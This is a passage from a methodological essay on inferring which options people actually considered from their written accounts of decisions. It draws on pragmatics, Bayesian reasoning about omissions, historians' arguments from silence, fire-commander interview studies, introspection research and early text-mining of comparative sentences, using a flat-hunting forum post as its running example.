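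Xie and Beck's own four experiments tested the reverse inference, from a person's remarks about how things could have gone differently to what the event was like. In one, participants read about two travellers who had missed a flight, only one of whom made such remarks. Participants tended to judge that this traveller had come closer to catching it. The second experiment also tested closeness in time. In the last two, participants similarly inferred from such remarks that an event had been controllable or exceptional. The number of remarks made no difference in the experiments that varied it.

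"I could have had Park Road" suggests that the writer came close to getting the flat there. But a writer can come close to an option without knowing about it. If the flat was listed the morning after the writer signed for Mill Street, they missed it by a day and never considered it. A reader can check whether the sentence relies on anything the writer learned later. For example, "I could have had Park Road, and the rent there hasn't gone up since" uses later information about the rent and is mostly about the present.

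People who make a decision and people who read about it also tend to imagine different alternatives. In *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*, Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues (2007) report eight studies of people who chose a problem and then failed to solve it. Readers imagined the person choosing differently, while people who had made the choice and failed imagined changes to the problem, such as having more time. In *Counterfactual thoughts about experienced, observed, and narrated events*, Pighin, Byrne and colleagues (2011) found that people who watched someone else fail imagined alternatives much like those imagined by the person who failed. They suggest that reading about an event engages people's attention less.

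On a forum, these two perspectives often appear on the same page. The writer may complain that the listing should have mentioned the bins under the window, while commenters reply that the writer should have rented somewhere else. An analyst who treats the whole thread as one account will add the commenters' options to the writer's choice set. The replies may be excellent evidence of what was feasible that week, but they are little evidence of what the writer had in mind.

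Blame makes it harder to tell whether the writer considered an option at the time. Someone who says "you should have had a survey done" is stating what a careful person would have considered, and the writer may adopt the criticism by replying, "I know, I should have had a survey done." The option then appears in the writer's own words, in the first person and the past tense, even if it had never occurred to them before the criticism.

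A writer who expresses regret or gives advice may also name options they did not consider when they made their decision. Someone who regrets not taking Park Road may be comparing their noisy neighbours with a flat they have only seen online. Advice is even less tied to the original decision, because it concerns the reader's options. A tenant who has learned the area over two years can recommend five streets they had never heard of when they moved in.

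### Options that serve the story

Another reason people mention things that didn't happen is that it makes a better story. The linguist William Labov, who studied how people talk about their own experiences, used the term "comparators" for the parts of a story that compare what happened with what didn't or might have. They include denials, questions and statements about what could have happened, and they help show listeners why the story is worth telling. In 1988 the literary scholar Gerald Prince coined a broader term, the "disnarrated", for events mentioned in a narrative that don't happen in it.

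A memoirist who writes "I could have turned back at the bridge" might be reporting a real decision, or might equally be marking the point after which everything went wrong. Because the sentence can serve either purpose, it is weak evidence that the writer considered turning back at the time. "I stood at the bridge for ten minutes and counted my money" is better evidence, though the writer could have invented that too.

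Writers may also name an option they rejected to make themselves look good. *Inventing racist roads not taken* (Effron, Miller and Monin, 2012) reports six experiments on how people use the bad things they didn't do. White participants who could point to a racist alternative to something they had done felt freer to act in morally dubious ways afterwards. Participants who had been made to feel insecure about their morality exaggerated how many such alternatives they had turned down. *The unhealthy road not taken* (Effron, Monin and Miller, 2013) reports a similar pattern in dieting, where people exaggerate how sinful their unchosen options were to justify a later indulgence.

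These experiments put people in situations designed to make them want moral credit, so they don't show how often reviewers or memoirists do the same. But they are a reason to be careful with an unchosen option that makes the writer look thrifty, brave or kind. Suppose the writer of the post had added that they "could have gone for the penthouse" at £1,600 a month. If they considered it, turning it down is evidence that they care about money, or at least that the penthouse wasn't worth another £700 a month to them. If they mentioned it only to seem sensible, an analyst who adds it to the reconstructed set makes a false inclusion and credits them with the restraint they wanted to show.

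## What can be inferred from an option the writer leaves out?

The post about Mill Street leaves out both the flat on Park Road and the option of staying put. The writer may never have noticed the Park Road flat, or may have dismissed the listing within seconds because the photographs showed damp. They may have viewed the flat but left it out because the post is about noise, and a second quiet flat had no bearing on that. They may have disliked the look of the neighbours and preferred not to admit it, or forgotten the flat by the time they wrote. They may have left out staying put because it seemed too obvious to mention.

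Even a quick dismissal counts as considering an option, so a writer failed to consider Park Road only if they never noticed it. An analyst therefore has to rule out every other explanation for the road's omission before concluding that the writer didn't consider it.

### Complete answers and examples

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand more than a speaker's literal words because they assume the speaker is cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* lists the maxims he thought cooperative speakers follow. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". In one of Grice's examples, a driver who is low on petrol is told that there is a station around the corner. The driver can infer that the station is probably open, because otherwise the reply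 would be no help, but not that it is the only station in town, because a driver needs only one.

Linguists call an answer exhaustive if it names everything that fits the question, and "mention-some" if it names only enough for the asker's purpose. If someone asks the writer, "Which flats did you look at?" and hears, "Mill Street and the one by the station," they can reasonably conclude that the writer looked at no others. If the question was "Is it hard to find somewhere quiet round here?", the same two flats are only examples, and leaving out Park Road is no evidence that the writer ignored it.

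An exhaustive reading also requires inferring that the speaker believes the omitted option doesn't apply. Westera (2013), in *Exhaustivity through the maxim of Relation*, gives an example in which a speaker is asked which of red, green and blue John likes and answers, "He likes blue." If she believed that he likes red, she should have said so, so she must lack that belief. But she may not know whether he likes red. Some linguists hold that Grice's maxims and logic alone can't justify concluding that she believes he doesn't. Westera argues that the maxim of relation justifies this conclusion, while Schulz and van Rooij, in *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, reach it by assuming that the speaker is as well informed as possible. That assumption is fairly safe for people describing their own flat hunt, at least until they start to forget. It is less safe to assume that they meant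 to give a complete answer.

Many theorists have assumed that questions ask for complete answers by default. Moyer and Degen, in *Who thinks wh-questions are exhaustive?*, tested this assumption on 995 questions from recorded conversations. Participants read each question after the ten lines that preceded it, then judged whether the speaker wanted to know about, for example, "a place", "every place" or "the place". Overall they preferred "the", which implies that only one answer exists. They favored "every" over "a" only for questions with "what", and "a" over "every" for "how", "why" and "when". Their judgments also depended on context. They gave most of the weight to "every" for "Where have you skied?", which came up in a conversation about a love of skiing, and to "a" when someone wanted an expert to recommend a computer brand.

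A post about why someone moved in effect answers a "why" question, so readers should expect a few reasons and enough flats to illustrate them. A question's grammar is an unreliable guide to how complete an answer to expect, and the asker's purpose is often more useful. Moyer and Syrett (2019), in *(Non-)exhaustivity in embedded questions*, found that people accept partial answers even to forms of question that theorists thought required complete ones. In Moyer and Degen's example, a tourist who asks where to get coffee wants one café, while a journalist writing about the town's cafés wants them all.

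### What people leave unsaid

Some of the best measurements of omission come from experiments on how people describe tool use. Grigoroglou and Papafragou (2016), in *Are children flexible speakers?*, showed people short videos of someone doing a task with a usual or an unusual tool, such as watering plants with a watering can or with a hat. Although adults who described the videos had seen both kinds of tool equally clearly, they named the unusual tools 87% of the time and the usual ones only 22%.

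Adults also named the tool more often when the listener couldn't see the video (64% of the time) than when the listener could (47%). In a second experiment, adults described one of two pictures that differed only in the tool. They named the tool about 91% of the time, whether or not it was unusual and whether or not the listener could see which picture they meant.

In *Tell it like it (usually) is(n't)*, Kapron-King, Fletcher and colleagues collected Reddit comments about doing something "with" or "without" a tool, and asked 206 people how typical each tool was for the task. The more typical the tool, the more likely commenters were to mention its absence rather than its presence. For example, commenters in the sample wrote about eating spaghetti with a spoon and eating chilli without one. The study covers only comments that mention a tool, so it can't show how often people don't mention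 a tool at all.

Readers notice when a writer states the obvious. In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) gave people stories in which, for instance, John comes back from the grocery shop. Before reading anything about payment, participants rated how often people like John do such routine things at about 86 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average was 72 among those who also read "He paid the cashier!", apparently because they took the remark to mean that John doesn't always pay. With a full stop instead of the exclamation mark, the rating fell only to 80. Ryzhova (2026), in *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*, gives a similar example, in which a story about a restaurant visit states that someone ate there.

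When a detail is missing, people tend to assume the ordinary one. *Effects of negation and knowledgeability on pragmatic inferences* (Rees and Rohde, 2022) gives the example of "Bill stopped the car", which suggests that he stopped it in the usual way. This tendency can mislead annotators as well as ordinary readers. Kravtchenko and Demberg cite earlier research in which people recalling stories about familiar routines had trouble distinguishing actions they had read about from actions the story only implied. An annotator who reads about a flat hunt might likewise remember a visit to a letting agent that the writer never described.

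These experiments concern things that happened, though, not options that went unchosen. Someone who watered the plants with a hat might mention the hat, but they have much less reason to mention the watering can they could have used. People may therefore mention rejected options less often than these figures suggest.

### The option of doing nothing

Almost every decision includes an option to leave things as they are, and people rarely mention it. A reader already knows that someone who moved house could have stayed, if their lease allowed it, so saying so would add little. Leaving this option out is therefore very weak evidence that the writer didn't think of it.

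If the writer does mention staying, a reader will look for a reason. "I could have stayed where I was" may suggest that staying was unusually attractive, or that somebody had asked why they left. A reader will also look for a reason when the writer denies something. Rees and Rohde showed invented text messages about fictional places to 408 people. Participants were much more likely to conclude from "There's no snow in Lausbern" that it usually snows there than to conclude from "There's snow" that it usually doesn't. By the same reasoning, "We didn't renew the lease this year" suggests that the writer usually renews.

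Participants drew these conclusions just as often when the sender was only passing through Lausbern and probably didn't know its usual weather. Analysts may make the same inference, so they should check separately whether the writer was in a position to know. A tenant whose landlord was selling might write "I didn't stay" even if staying was never an option.

An analyst who includes only the options a writer names will nearly always omit the option of doing nothing. If a writer describes moving home but never mentions the option of staying, the terms of their lease and their reason for moving are better evidence of whether they considered it than the omission is.

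### Turning silence into a probability

Suppose an analyst finds that the agent for Mill Street also listed Park Road on the same page. After taking the writer's choice into account, the analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the writer considered Park Road. Suppose also that 30% of people who considered it would name it in such a post, as would 5% of people who didn't.

Of 1,000 writers in this position, 600 considered the Park Road flat, and 420 of them don't name it. The other 400 didn't consider it, and 380 of them don't name it. So 800 writers don't name the flat, and 420 of those (52.5%) considered it.

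In general, let c be the probability, before looking at whether the writer names the option, that they considered it. Let m be the mention rate and f the rate at which people name an option they did not consider. By Bayes' rule,

P(considered | not named) = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + (1 − c)(1 − f)].

With c = 0.6, m = 0.3 and f = 0.05, this gives 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.38) = 0.525. If the writer had named the flat, the corresponding sum would be

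P(considered | named) = cm / [cm + (1 − c)f] = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.90.

Naming the flat multiplies the odds that the writer considered it by m/f, which is 6. Leaving it out multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − f), or about 0.74. The omission is weak evidence here because most people who considered the flat wouldn't have named it. If the mention rate were 0.9, the omission would lower the probability from 60% to about 14%.

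The rule "not named, so not considered" is correct only if m is 1, meaning that writers name every option they considered. If m equals f, the rate at which writers name options they did not consider, an omission is no evidence either way. If m is lower than f, an omission is some evidence that the writer did consider the option. For instance, people who seriously thought about moving back in with their parents might mention it less often than people who only joke about it.

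For staying put, suppose c is 0.8, m is 0.1 and f is 0.05. Silence then lowers the probability only from 80% to 79%.

A writer's silence about an option can also be evidence of how seriously they considered it. Suppose that half of the people who considered Park Road dismissed it at a glance and the other half weighed it carefully. If 5% of the first group and 55% of the second would name it, the mention rate among everyone who considered it is still 0.3. When the writer doesn't mention the flat, the probability that they weighed it carefully falls from 30% to 17%, while the probability that they dismissed it at a glance rises from 30% to 36%. So if the writer did consider Park Road, they probably dismissed it at a glance.

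### Genre, length and audience

The mention rates in this table are guesses, with c and f as before.

| Text | Mention rate | Probability that the writer considered Park Road, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| One-line review of Mill Street | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Forum post explaining the move | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Long guide comparing local flats | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Reply to "Which flats did you look at?" | 0.90 | 0.14 |

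A short text leaves little room for rejected options. If a writer weighed three other flats and has space to name one at random, each has a one in three chance of being mentioned, and that falls to one in nine if they weighed nine. Omitting a particular flat is therefore weaker evidence that the writer never considered it if they probably considered many. The evidence is stronger when a writer has named six flats and left out only Park Road, because they evidently had the space.

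However, writers don't pick their examples at random. The station flat helps explain why the writer paid £900 for quiet, while Park Road, which was quiet and cheaper, makes that choice harder to explain. The writer might omit Park Road to keep the story simple, or mention it because they expect awkward questions. Its mention rate could therefore differ considerably from that for the station flat, even in the same post.

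The audience can also affect how often writers leave out options. In *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices* (2002), people retelling stories were more likely to name an unusual tool when their listener couldn't see a picture of the main action. Likewise, someone writing about a flat search doesn't need to list the flats for a partner who came to every viewing, but might for a friend abroad, unless the friend doesn't care about them.

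### When an argument from silence is sound

Historians have long argued about what they can conclude when a document doesn't mention something. Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, accept an omission as evidence in two cases. In the first, the author meant to record every fact of a certain kind and must have known them all. Tacitus set out to list the peoples of Germany, so they take a people's absence from his list as proof that it did not then exist. In the second, the fact was too striking to leave out. They argue that if the Franks had held regular assemblies, Gregory of Tours could not have described the lives of the Frankish kings without mentioning those assemblies.

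A spreadsheet listing every flat the writer looked at would meet the first condition. For the second, suppose the writer had lost a deposit on Park Road. They would probably mention that in a long account of the move, though perhaps not if they were ashamed of it. The post about Mill Street meets neither condition.

Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, describes a stricter test that John Lange drew from books on historical method in 1966. Lange required both that the author meant to list every event of that kind and that the author could not have overlooked the missing one. He thought the argument was suggestive rather than conclusive even when both conditions were met. In the formula, meeting them brings m close to 1 but not all the way.

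Duncan doubts that anyone can put a number on how likely a writer was to mention something, which Bayes' rule requires. He concludes that the argument depends on expert judgement. That seems too pessimistic for texts about choices, because researchers can measure mention rates when they know what people saw, as Grigoroglou and Papafragou did with tools. An analyst without such data can still try a range of values. For Park Road, mention rates between 0.1 and 0.5 give probabilities between 59% and 44%, so a rough guess is enough to show that the writer's silence is inconclusive.

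Experts can also expect a writer to mention too much. History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps' *Rule 10 for history of philosophy* warns that what readers expect a philosopher to mention depends largely on the readers' own interests. An analyst who has spent a week with the listings may think nobody could ignore a quiet flat at £800, but the writer may have seen it only as one of forty photographs on a phone.

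A writer may also have mentioned an option in a text that someone later suppressed. Langlois and Seignobos warn that the lack of surviving documents recording peasants' complaints does not show that the peasants were content, since officials could prevent such complaints from being published. Similarly, if a letting agent's website removes reviews that name rival agents' flats, the absence of those flats from the remaining reviews is no evidence about whether the tenants considered them.

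The absence of evidence is more informative when someone has looked for it. Duncan attributes this point to Christopher Stephens, who used Bayes' rule to analyse arguments from absent evidence. Suppose an analyst finds three posts by the same writer about the move, and none mentions Park Road. If each post had an independent 30% chance of naming a flat the writer considered, and a 5% chance of naming one they didn't, the probability that the writer considered Park Road falls from 60% to about 38%. But the posts are unlikely to be independent, because a writer who left Park Road out of one post because they disliked the look of the neighbours would probably leave it out of all three.

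## Do accounts of past decisions report the options people had in mind?

An analyst who could interview the writer of the Mill Street post might ask whether they had considered Park Road. The answer would depend on what the writer remembered, and possibly on how the analyst asked. Psychologists who interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s faced this problem and described in detail how they handled it.

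Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, questioned 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The researchers divided the incidents into 156 decision points, meaning moments when the officer could have done something else. Officers usually said they hadn't thought of any alternative, and they rarely felt they had made a decision. The researchers had expected them to compare two options at a time, since a fire leaves no time to compare more.

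| How the officer decided | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical situation and did the typical thing | 127 | 81% |
| Deliberated between options | 18 | 12% |
| Constructed an option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

In one of the deliberated cases, an officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could use what remained of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder, which he judged safer. Eight of the 18 deliberated decisions came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which lasted a week and was far outside the local crews' experience. Excluding that fire, officers deliberated at 10 of 134 decision points, or 7%.

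Officers sometimes considered several options without comparing them. One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling from a support for a motorway sign. He thought of the standard harness but rejected it because his crew would have to turn her over to attach it. He rejected a standard strap for similar reasons, could not think of a simple enough way to use the strap differently, and settled on a ladder belt. All this took less than a minute. The harness and the strap belong in his consideration set because he evaluated each of them, even though he never compared the options.

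The ladder belt was too big for the woman, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. His account therefore includes the rope, a feasible option that he hadn't considered during the rescue. An analyst can leave it out of the reconstructed set only if they know when he thought of it.

### Where the alternatives came from

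Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked about each decision, including what other options the officer had considered. When officers couldn't name any, the interviewers asked what a novice might be foolish enough to try. Sometimes the interviewers had to suggest an option themselves. They counted a moment as a decision point as long as they ended up with at least two options.

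Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain that the alternatives recorded with this method may be ones the person considered or ones somebody else might have chosen. They call the analysis "largely inferential". This suited their purpose of finding out what experts know that novices don't.

Treating those lists as consideration sets would be a serious mistake. Every decision point has at least one unchosen option on record, but at 127 of the 156 the officer apparently had only one option in mind. If the officers' accounts are right, an analyst who assumed that the officers considered every listed option would make a false inclusion at 81% of the decision points. The same error can occur when annotators list what the writer of a forum post "could have done". Their lists may be good estimates of the feasible set, but annotators should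 record separately what the writer thought of at the time.

A convincing reason for rejecting an option doesn't prove that someone considered it, either. At a house fire, one officer sent a crew with a hose through the front door. The interviewers asked about going round the back and breaking the windows, which might have been faster. He had never considered it, but he had a good reason not to do it. Water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house. He could also say when it might be right, for example if the house was empty. Similarly, if an interviewer asks about Park Road, the writer might look it up on a map and then reply that it is too far from the bus stop.

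Klein and colleagues had no formal measure of how often two coders would agree. Coding took three to seven hours per incident, so they relied on colleagues to criticise each analysis and on the two principal investigators to reread it. Those checks can catch slips, but they don't show whether someone outside the team would have found the same decision points. The report's counts also differ slightly between its tables and its discussion, though this hardly affects the main finding. The tables put 29 decisions in the categories that involved more than one option, 18 of them deliberated, while the discussion gives 28 with more than one option and 16 with any comparison.

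The interviews were loosely based on an older method, in which people describe important events from their work. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists questionable reliability among the method's disadvantages.

### Did the officers really think of only one option?

The interviewers deliberately pressed officers to describe careful comparisons of options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they couldn't. Officers who wanted to please the interviewers would have reported more options. Klein and colleagues therefore doubt that the officers were shaping their answers to please, though they accept that the officers' memories could be wrong.

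An officer could easily forget an idea that he dismissed in two seconds. Thirteen of the 32 incidents happened more than a year before the interview, four of those more than five years before. Experienced officers may also prefer to think of themselves as people who just know what to do.

In a later study, *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) reduced the problem of memory by interviewing commanders while a large forest fire was still burning. They examined 110 decision points from 17 commanders. The commanders again made most decisions by recognising a familiar situation, so forgetting over months or years probably doesn't explain the earlier result. However, 28% of the decisions concerned organisational matters, such as negotiating with other people, and in most of those the commanders evaluated several options at the same time.

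Taynor and colleagues also describe a study in which inexperienced fire commanders deliberated over options more than experts did. Someone looking for a flat probably resembles the inexperienced commanders more than the experts. Most people move house rarely and have days to decide, so the fireground results are a poor basis for assuming the writer considered only Mill Street. They would be more relevant to a memoir in which a surgeon or pilot describes an emergency.

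### One option or two?

People outside emergencies also describe decisions with very few options. In 1997, Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff discussed in-depth interviews in which adolescent girls described tough decisions they had made. According to *Adolescent Decision Making* (Fischhoff, Crowell and Kipke, 1999), the girls often saw a single either-or choice rather than a series of options. For instance, a girl might have asked herself whether to go to a party without thinking of other ways to spend the evening.

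That choice still has two options, because she could stay at home. But if an analyst adds the cinema and a friend's house because a sensible person would think of them, the list may include two options she never considered. Fischhoff and colleagues also mention a study of contraception in which girls equated birth control with the pill and so didn't consider other methods. A list of every available contraceptive would badly misrepresent what those girls had chosen between.

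Managers may also seldom consider more than one option. The blog post *Book review: Decisive, by Chip and Dan Heath* says that a 1993 study by Paul Nutt, who researched decisions in organisations, found that only 29% of teams considered more than one alternative. This figure comes through a popular book and then a review of it, so it is best treated as rough. It also depends on what counts as an alternative. If a board considers buying a rival company, one researcher might record one alternative, the purchase, while another records two, buying and not buying. The 29% therefore can't be compared directly with the 19% of fireground decisions that involved more than one option.

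### What people can say about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

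Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with plausible theories about why anyone would make them. However, they accepted that people know what they are paying attention to at a given moment. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but they presumably knew there were four pairs on the table. For the same reason, "I looked at the station flat" is easier to trust than "I turned it down because of the noise".

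People may also know that they had an idea without knowing where it came from. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier brushed against one cord and set it swinging. They typically realised within 45 seconds that they could tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint. Likewise, a writer may remember considering Park Road but not that a friend had mentioned it that morning.

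People can even defend a choice they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26% when it included people who said later that they had noticed something. Some participants gave reasons that referred to details found only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings.

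The researchers called this choice blindness. It is strong evidence that people can invent a sincere, specific reason on the spot. But the participants chose between strangers' faces with nothing at stake, and some saw each pair for only two seconds. Nobody who has moved into Mill Street will believe they chose the station flat. The experiment casts more doubt on the reasons that person gives than on which flat they say they chose, including whether they compared the two on price and noise when choosing.

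People can also misremember what the options were like. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson asked people to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. Later, participants saw a list of features and tried to remember which option each belonged to. They attributed more of the good features to the option they had chosen than to the one they had rejected, both in their correct answers and in their mistakes. In some cases they also attributed more of the bad features to the rejected option.

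Such errors can bias inferred preferences even when the analyst has the right consideration set. Suppose the station flat had the better kitchen, but the writer remembers Mill Street as having it. An analyst who believes this account will conclude that the writer paid the extra £150 a month for quiet and a good kitchen together. In fact, the writer paid the extra £150 and gave up the better kitchen to get quiet, so they valued quiet at more than £150 a month.

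### Reports during and after a decision

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to during a task, and that saying those thoughts aloud may slow people down but needn't change how they think. People can also report a thought soon afterwards, while they still remember it. But when a researcher asks about something they never attended to, such as the general reason for their behaviour, they have to work out an answer, and it may be wrong.

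Klein and colleagues cite this reply in defence of their interviews, in which they asked officers to recreate what they had been seeing, hearing and thinking at particular moments, rather than simply asking why they had acted. The defence works well for the question "What other options were considered?", which is about thoughts the officer may have had. It works less well for the questions about how the officer selected an option and what rule he was following, which are closer to the kind that people answer by guessing. The interviews also took place weeks or years after most of the fires, so evidence about people who think aloud during a task supports them only indirectly.

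Asking people to think aloud as they decide also has limits. Klein and MacGregor point out that researchers can't schedule unusual emergencies, and that the people handling them are usually unwilling to give a commentary. A person who immediately recognises what to do may also have very little to report.

For written accounts, the nearest equivalent is often a post from before the choice. If the writer had asked a forum, "Should we take Mill Street or the flat by the station?", that would be good evidence that they were weighing both. Regret or loyalty to the chosen flat couldn't have affected the post, because they hadn't yet chosen. The post wouldn't be a complete record of their options, since they might have found another flat the next day or followed a suggestion in the replies.

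### Time, prompting and outcome

The date of an account can affect which options it reports, even when the writer has forgotten nothing. *Decision Structuring in Important Real-Life Choices* (Galotti, 2007) compares five studies of real decisions and reports that people considered fewer options as time passed, though they kept using about the same number of criteria. Someone who begins with eight flats and ends with two could truthfully give either number, so an analyst needs to know which stage an account describes. An account from the day of the decision is likely to be the best source for the final few options, but an earlier one may include flats that the writer had ruled out by that day.

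The longer after a decision an account was written, the less confidence an analyst should generally have in its report of the options, especially those the writer dismissed quickly rather than visited or argued about. Klein and colleagues reported that fire chiefs vividly remembered their most challenging incidents even five to ten years later. But the chiefs may not have remembered every idea they had while fighting those fires. An option that first appears in a later account isn't necessarily invented, because people sometimes recall in a second interview something they missed in the first.

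Prompting has different effects on "yes" and "no". Suppose there is a 30% chance that the writer considered Park Road. In an unprompted account, 20% of people who considered it would name it as something they had weighed, as would 1% of people who hadn't. If an interviewer asks about it directly, 80% of those who considered it say yes, but so do 20% of those who didn't, perhaps because they have seen the listing since or want to seem thorough. With these invented rates, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that the writer considered it:

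| Type of account | Writer says they considered it | Writer doesn't mention it, or says no |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 90% | 26% |
| Directly prompted | 63% | 10% |

Mentioning an option spontaneously is therefore better evidence that someone considered it than answering "yes" when asked. If they didn't consider it, an answer of "no" is better evidence of that than silence. This is one reason to take the fire officers seriously when they insisted that they hadn't thought of an option. Interviewers can get some of both advantages by asking for the full story first, as Klein and colleagues did, and suggesting options only at the end. They should also note which options they suggested, because editing the transcript into a continuous story may hide this.

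The outcome of a decision can distort a later account of the options. If the move went well, the writer may remember Mill Street as better than it was and forget that Park Road was a serious alternative. If it went badly, they may add options in hindsight, as the officer did with the rope.

Satisfaction with a decision might also affect how thorough people remember being. The review of *Decisive* mentions a University of Kiel study in which decision processes with several options produced six times as many "very good" decisions. Considering more options may well improve decisions, but people gave those ratings in retrospect, so part of the difference could come from satisfied people remembering that they weighed more options. An email asking the agent about Park Road, sent before the writer signed the lease, would not have this problem.

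## How are named alternatives extracted from text?

Someone studying a single move can read the post and list the flats by hand, but researchers comparing thousands of decisions need software. The programs they built before large language models handled only part of this extraction. A language model can attempt all of it in one or two requests, which makes it easy to forget how many separate judgements are involved.

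### From a sentence to a list of options

Extracting named alternatives from text involves finding the decision, finding each mention of an option, merging different names for the same option, labelling each option as chosen, rejected or hypothetical, and attaching the writer's reasons. These steps can be done by hand for a short post such as "I recently moved to a flat on Mill Street, which is quiet and costs £900 a month, because the one by the station was noisy, though cheaper at £750."

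"I recently moved" could refer to deciding to leave the old home or deciding which flat to rent. The reason that follows contrasts two flats, so the post is probably about the second decision. If it were about the first, staying in the old home would be the main alternative. Longer posts often describe several decisions, and an analyst who treats them as one may list hiring a van as an alternative to renting a flat by the station.

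The post mentions two options, "a flat on Mill Street" and "the one by the station". A program that searches for the word "flat" would miss the second. An option can also be an action, as in "We thought about waiting until spring", where no noun names the option.

Merging is trivial here because the writer uses one name for each flat. In a longer post, the writer might also call Mill Street "Mill St", "the new place" and "the £900 one". A program that failed to merge these names would list four flats instead of one, adding three false inclusions. A program that merged too freely would make false exclusions, for example by treating "the flat by the station" and "the basement on Station Road" as one flat when they are different.

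Mill Street is clearly the chosen option. The station flat gets the label "rejected", although the writer never quite says they turned it down, and the reader has to infer this from the word "because". The label "hypothetical" is for options the writer mentions without showing that they were available or considered at the time, such as a flat they "could have had".

Each reason then needs an option and a direction. The clause about the station flat explains why the writer didn't take it, but "cheaper" is a point in its favour. A program that scored the whole clause as negative would record low rent as a drawback. The finished record looks like this:

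| Option | Words in the post | Label | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | "a flat on Mill Street" | chosen | quiet | £900 a month |
| By the station | "the one by the station" | rejected | £750 a month | noisy |

Real posts are usually messier. Suppose the writer had written, "Nearly took the one by the station but you could hear every train. Mill St it is. My dad reckons we should have bought." The record should now have a third row for buying, labelled "hypothetical", with a note that the father raised it. The post no longer gives the rents or states a reason for choosing Mill Street. An analyst may reasonably guess that Mill Street was quieter, but that guess shouldn't go in the column for what the writer wrote.

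The column of quoted words is worth keeping even in a very large study, because it lets anyone check that an option is in the text. If an option has no quoted words beside it, the analyst or the software supplied it.

### Finding sentences that compare things

Early programs looked for comparisons. In *Identifying Comparative Sentences in Text Documents* (2006), Jindal and Liu tried to find them in product reviews, forum discussions and news articles. Comparative words alone don't reliably identify comparisons. "I cannot agree with you more" contains "more" but compares nothing, and a sentence can compare two phones without any such word by saying that one has Bluetooth and the other doesn't.

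One program for finding comparisons in text worked in two stages. The first kept every sentence that contained at least one of 83 keywords and key phrases, which included words like "prefer" and "beat" and four grammatical tags that covered all comparative and superlative adjectives and adverbs. This stage kept 94% of the comparisons, but only 32% of the sentences it kept were comparisons.

The second stage removed the false alarms. The program replaced up to three words on either side of each keyword with their parts of speech, which made "Intel is better than AMD" look much like "Laptops are smaller than desktop PCs". It then used sentences that four people had labelled by hand to learn which patterns tend to occur in comparisons. The researchers added 13 rules that were more complicated, and a standard statistical classifier weighed all the patterns in a sentence together.

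The program found 81% of the 905 comparisons in a set of 5,890 sentences, which is about 730, and missed about 170. It also wrongly flagged about 195 sentences, so 79% of the sentences it picked out were comparisons. It made more of these errors in forum posts and news articles than in reviews, because long sentences tend to match many patterns by accident.

The program would probably have caught the post about Mill Street. One kind of hand-written rule matches sentences that contain a comparative and a word like "though" or "but", as in "noisy, though cheaper". The first stage would have discarded "We viewed the station flat and said no" because it has no keyword, even though an outright rejection is better evidence that the writer considered the flat. It would have kept "Mill Street was the best flat we saw", but that sentence doesn't name any of the other flats.

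Jindal and Liu first worked on finding comparative sentences, and left the questions of what was being compared and which came out better to a second paper. Varathan, Giachanou and Crestani (2017), in *Comparative Opinion Mining*, review about 38 papers from the following decade and divide the work into finding the sentence, the things compared, the relation between them and the features on which they differ. These categories cover the mentions of options and some of the reasons, but not whether the writer was ever choosing between the two things.

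Varathan and colleagues consider comparisons more informative than simple praise because, they argue, comparisons come mainly from people with experience of both products. But someone who has owned two phones may have bought them three years apart, without ever choosing between them.

Comparisons are also fairly rare. Varathan and colleagues cite an estimate that comparisons make up 10% of opinionated text, and the share is almost the same in the review sentences that Jindal and Liu labelled. This method therefore doesn't apply to most of what reviewers write.

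### Counting products that people mention together

Another approach is to count how often products appear in the same message. Netzer, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Mine Your Own Business*, used it to work out which diabetes drugs and which cars consumers see as competitors, without interviewing anyone. According to Columbia Business School, where Netzer works, the car data came from an Edmunds.com forum about sedans and contained more than 860,000 messages, or close to six million sentences.

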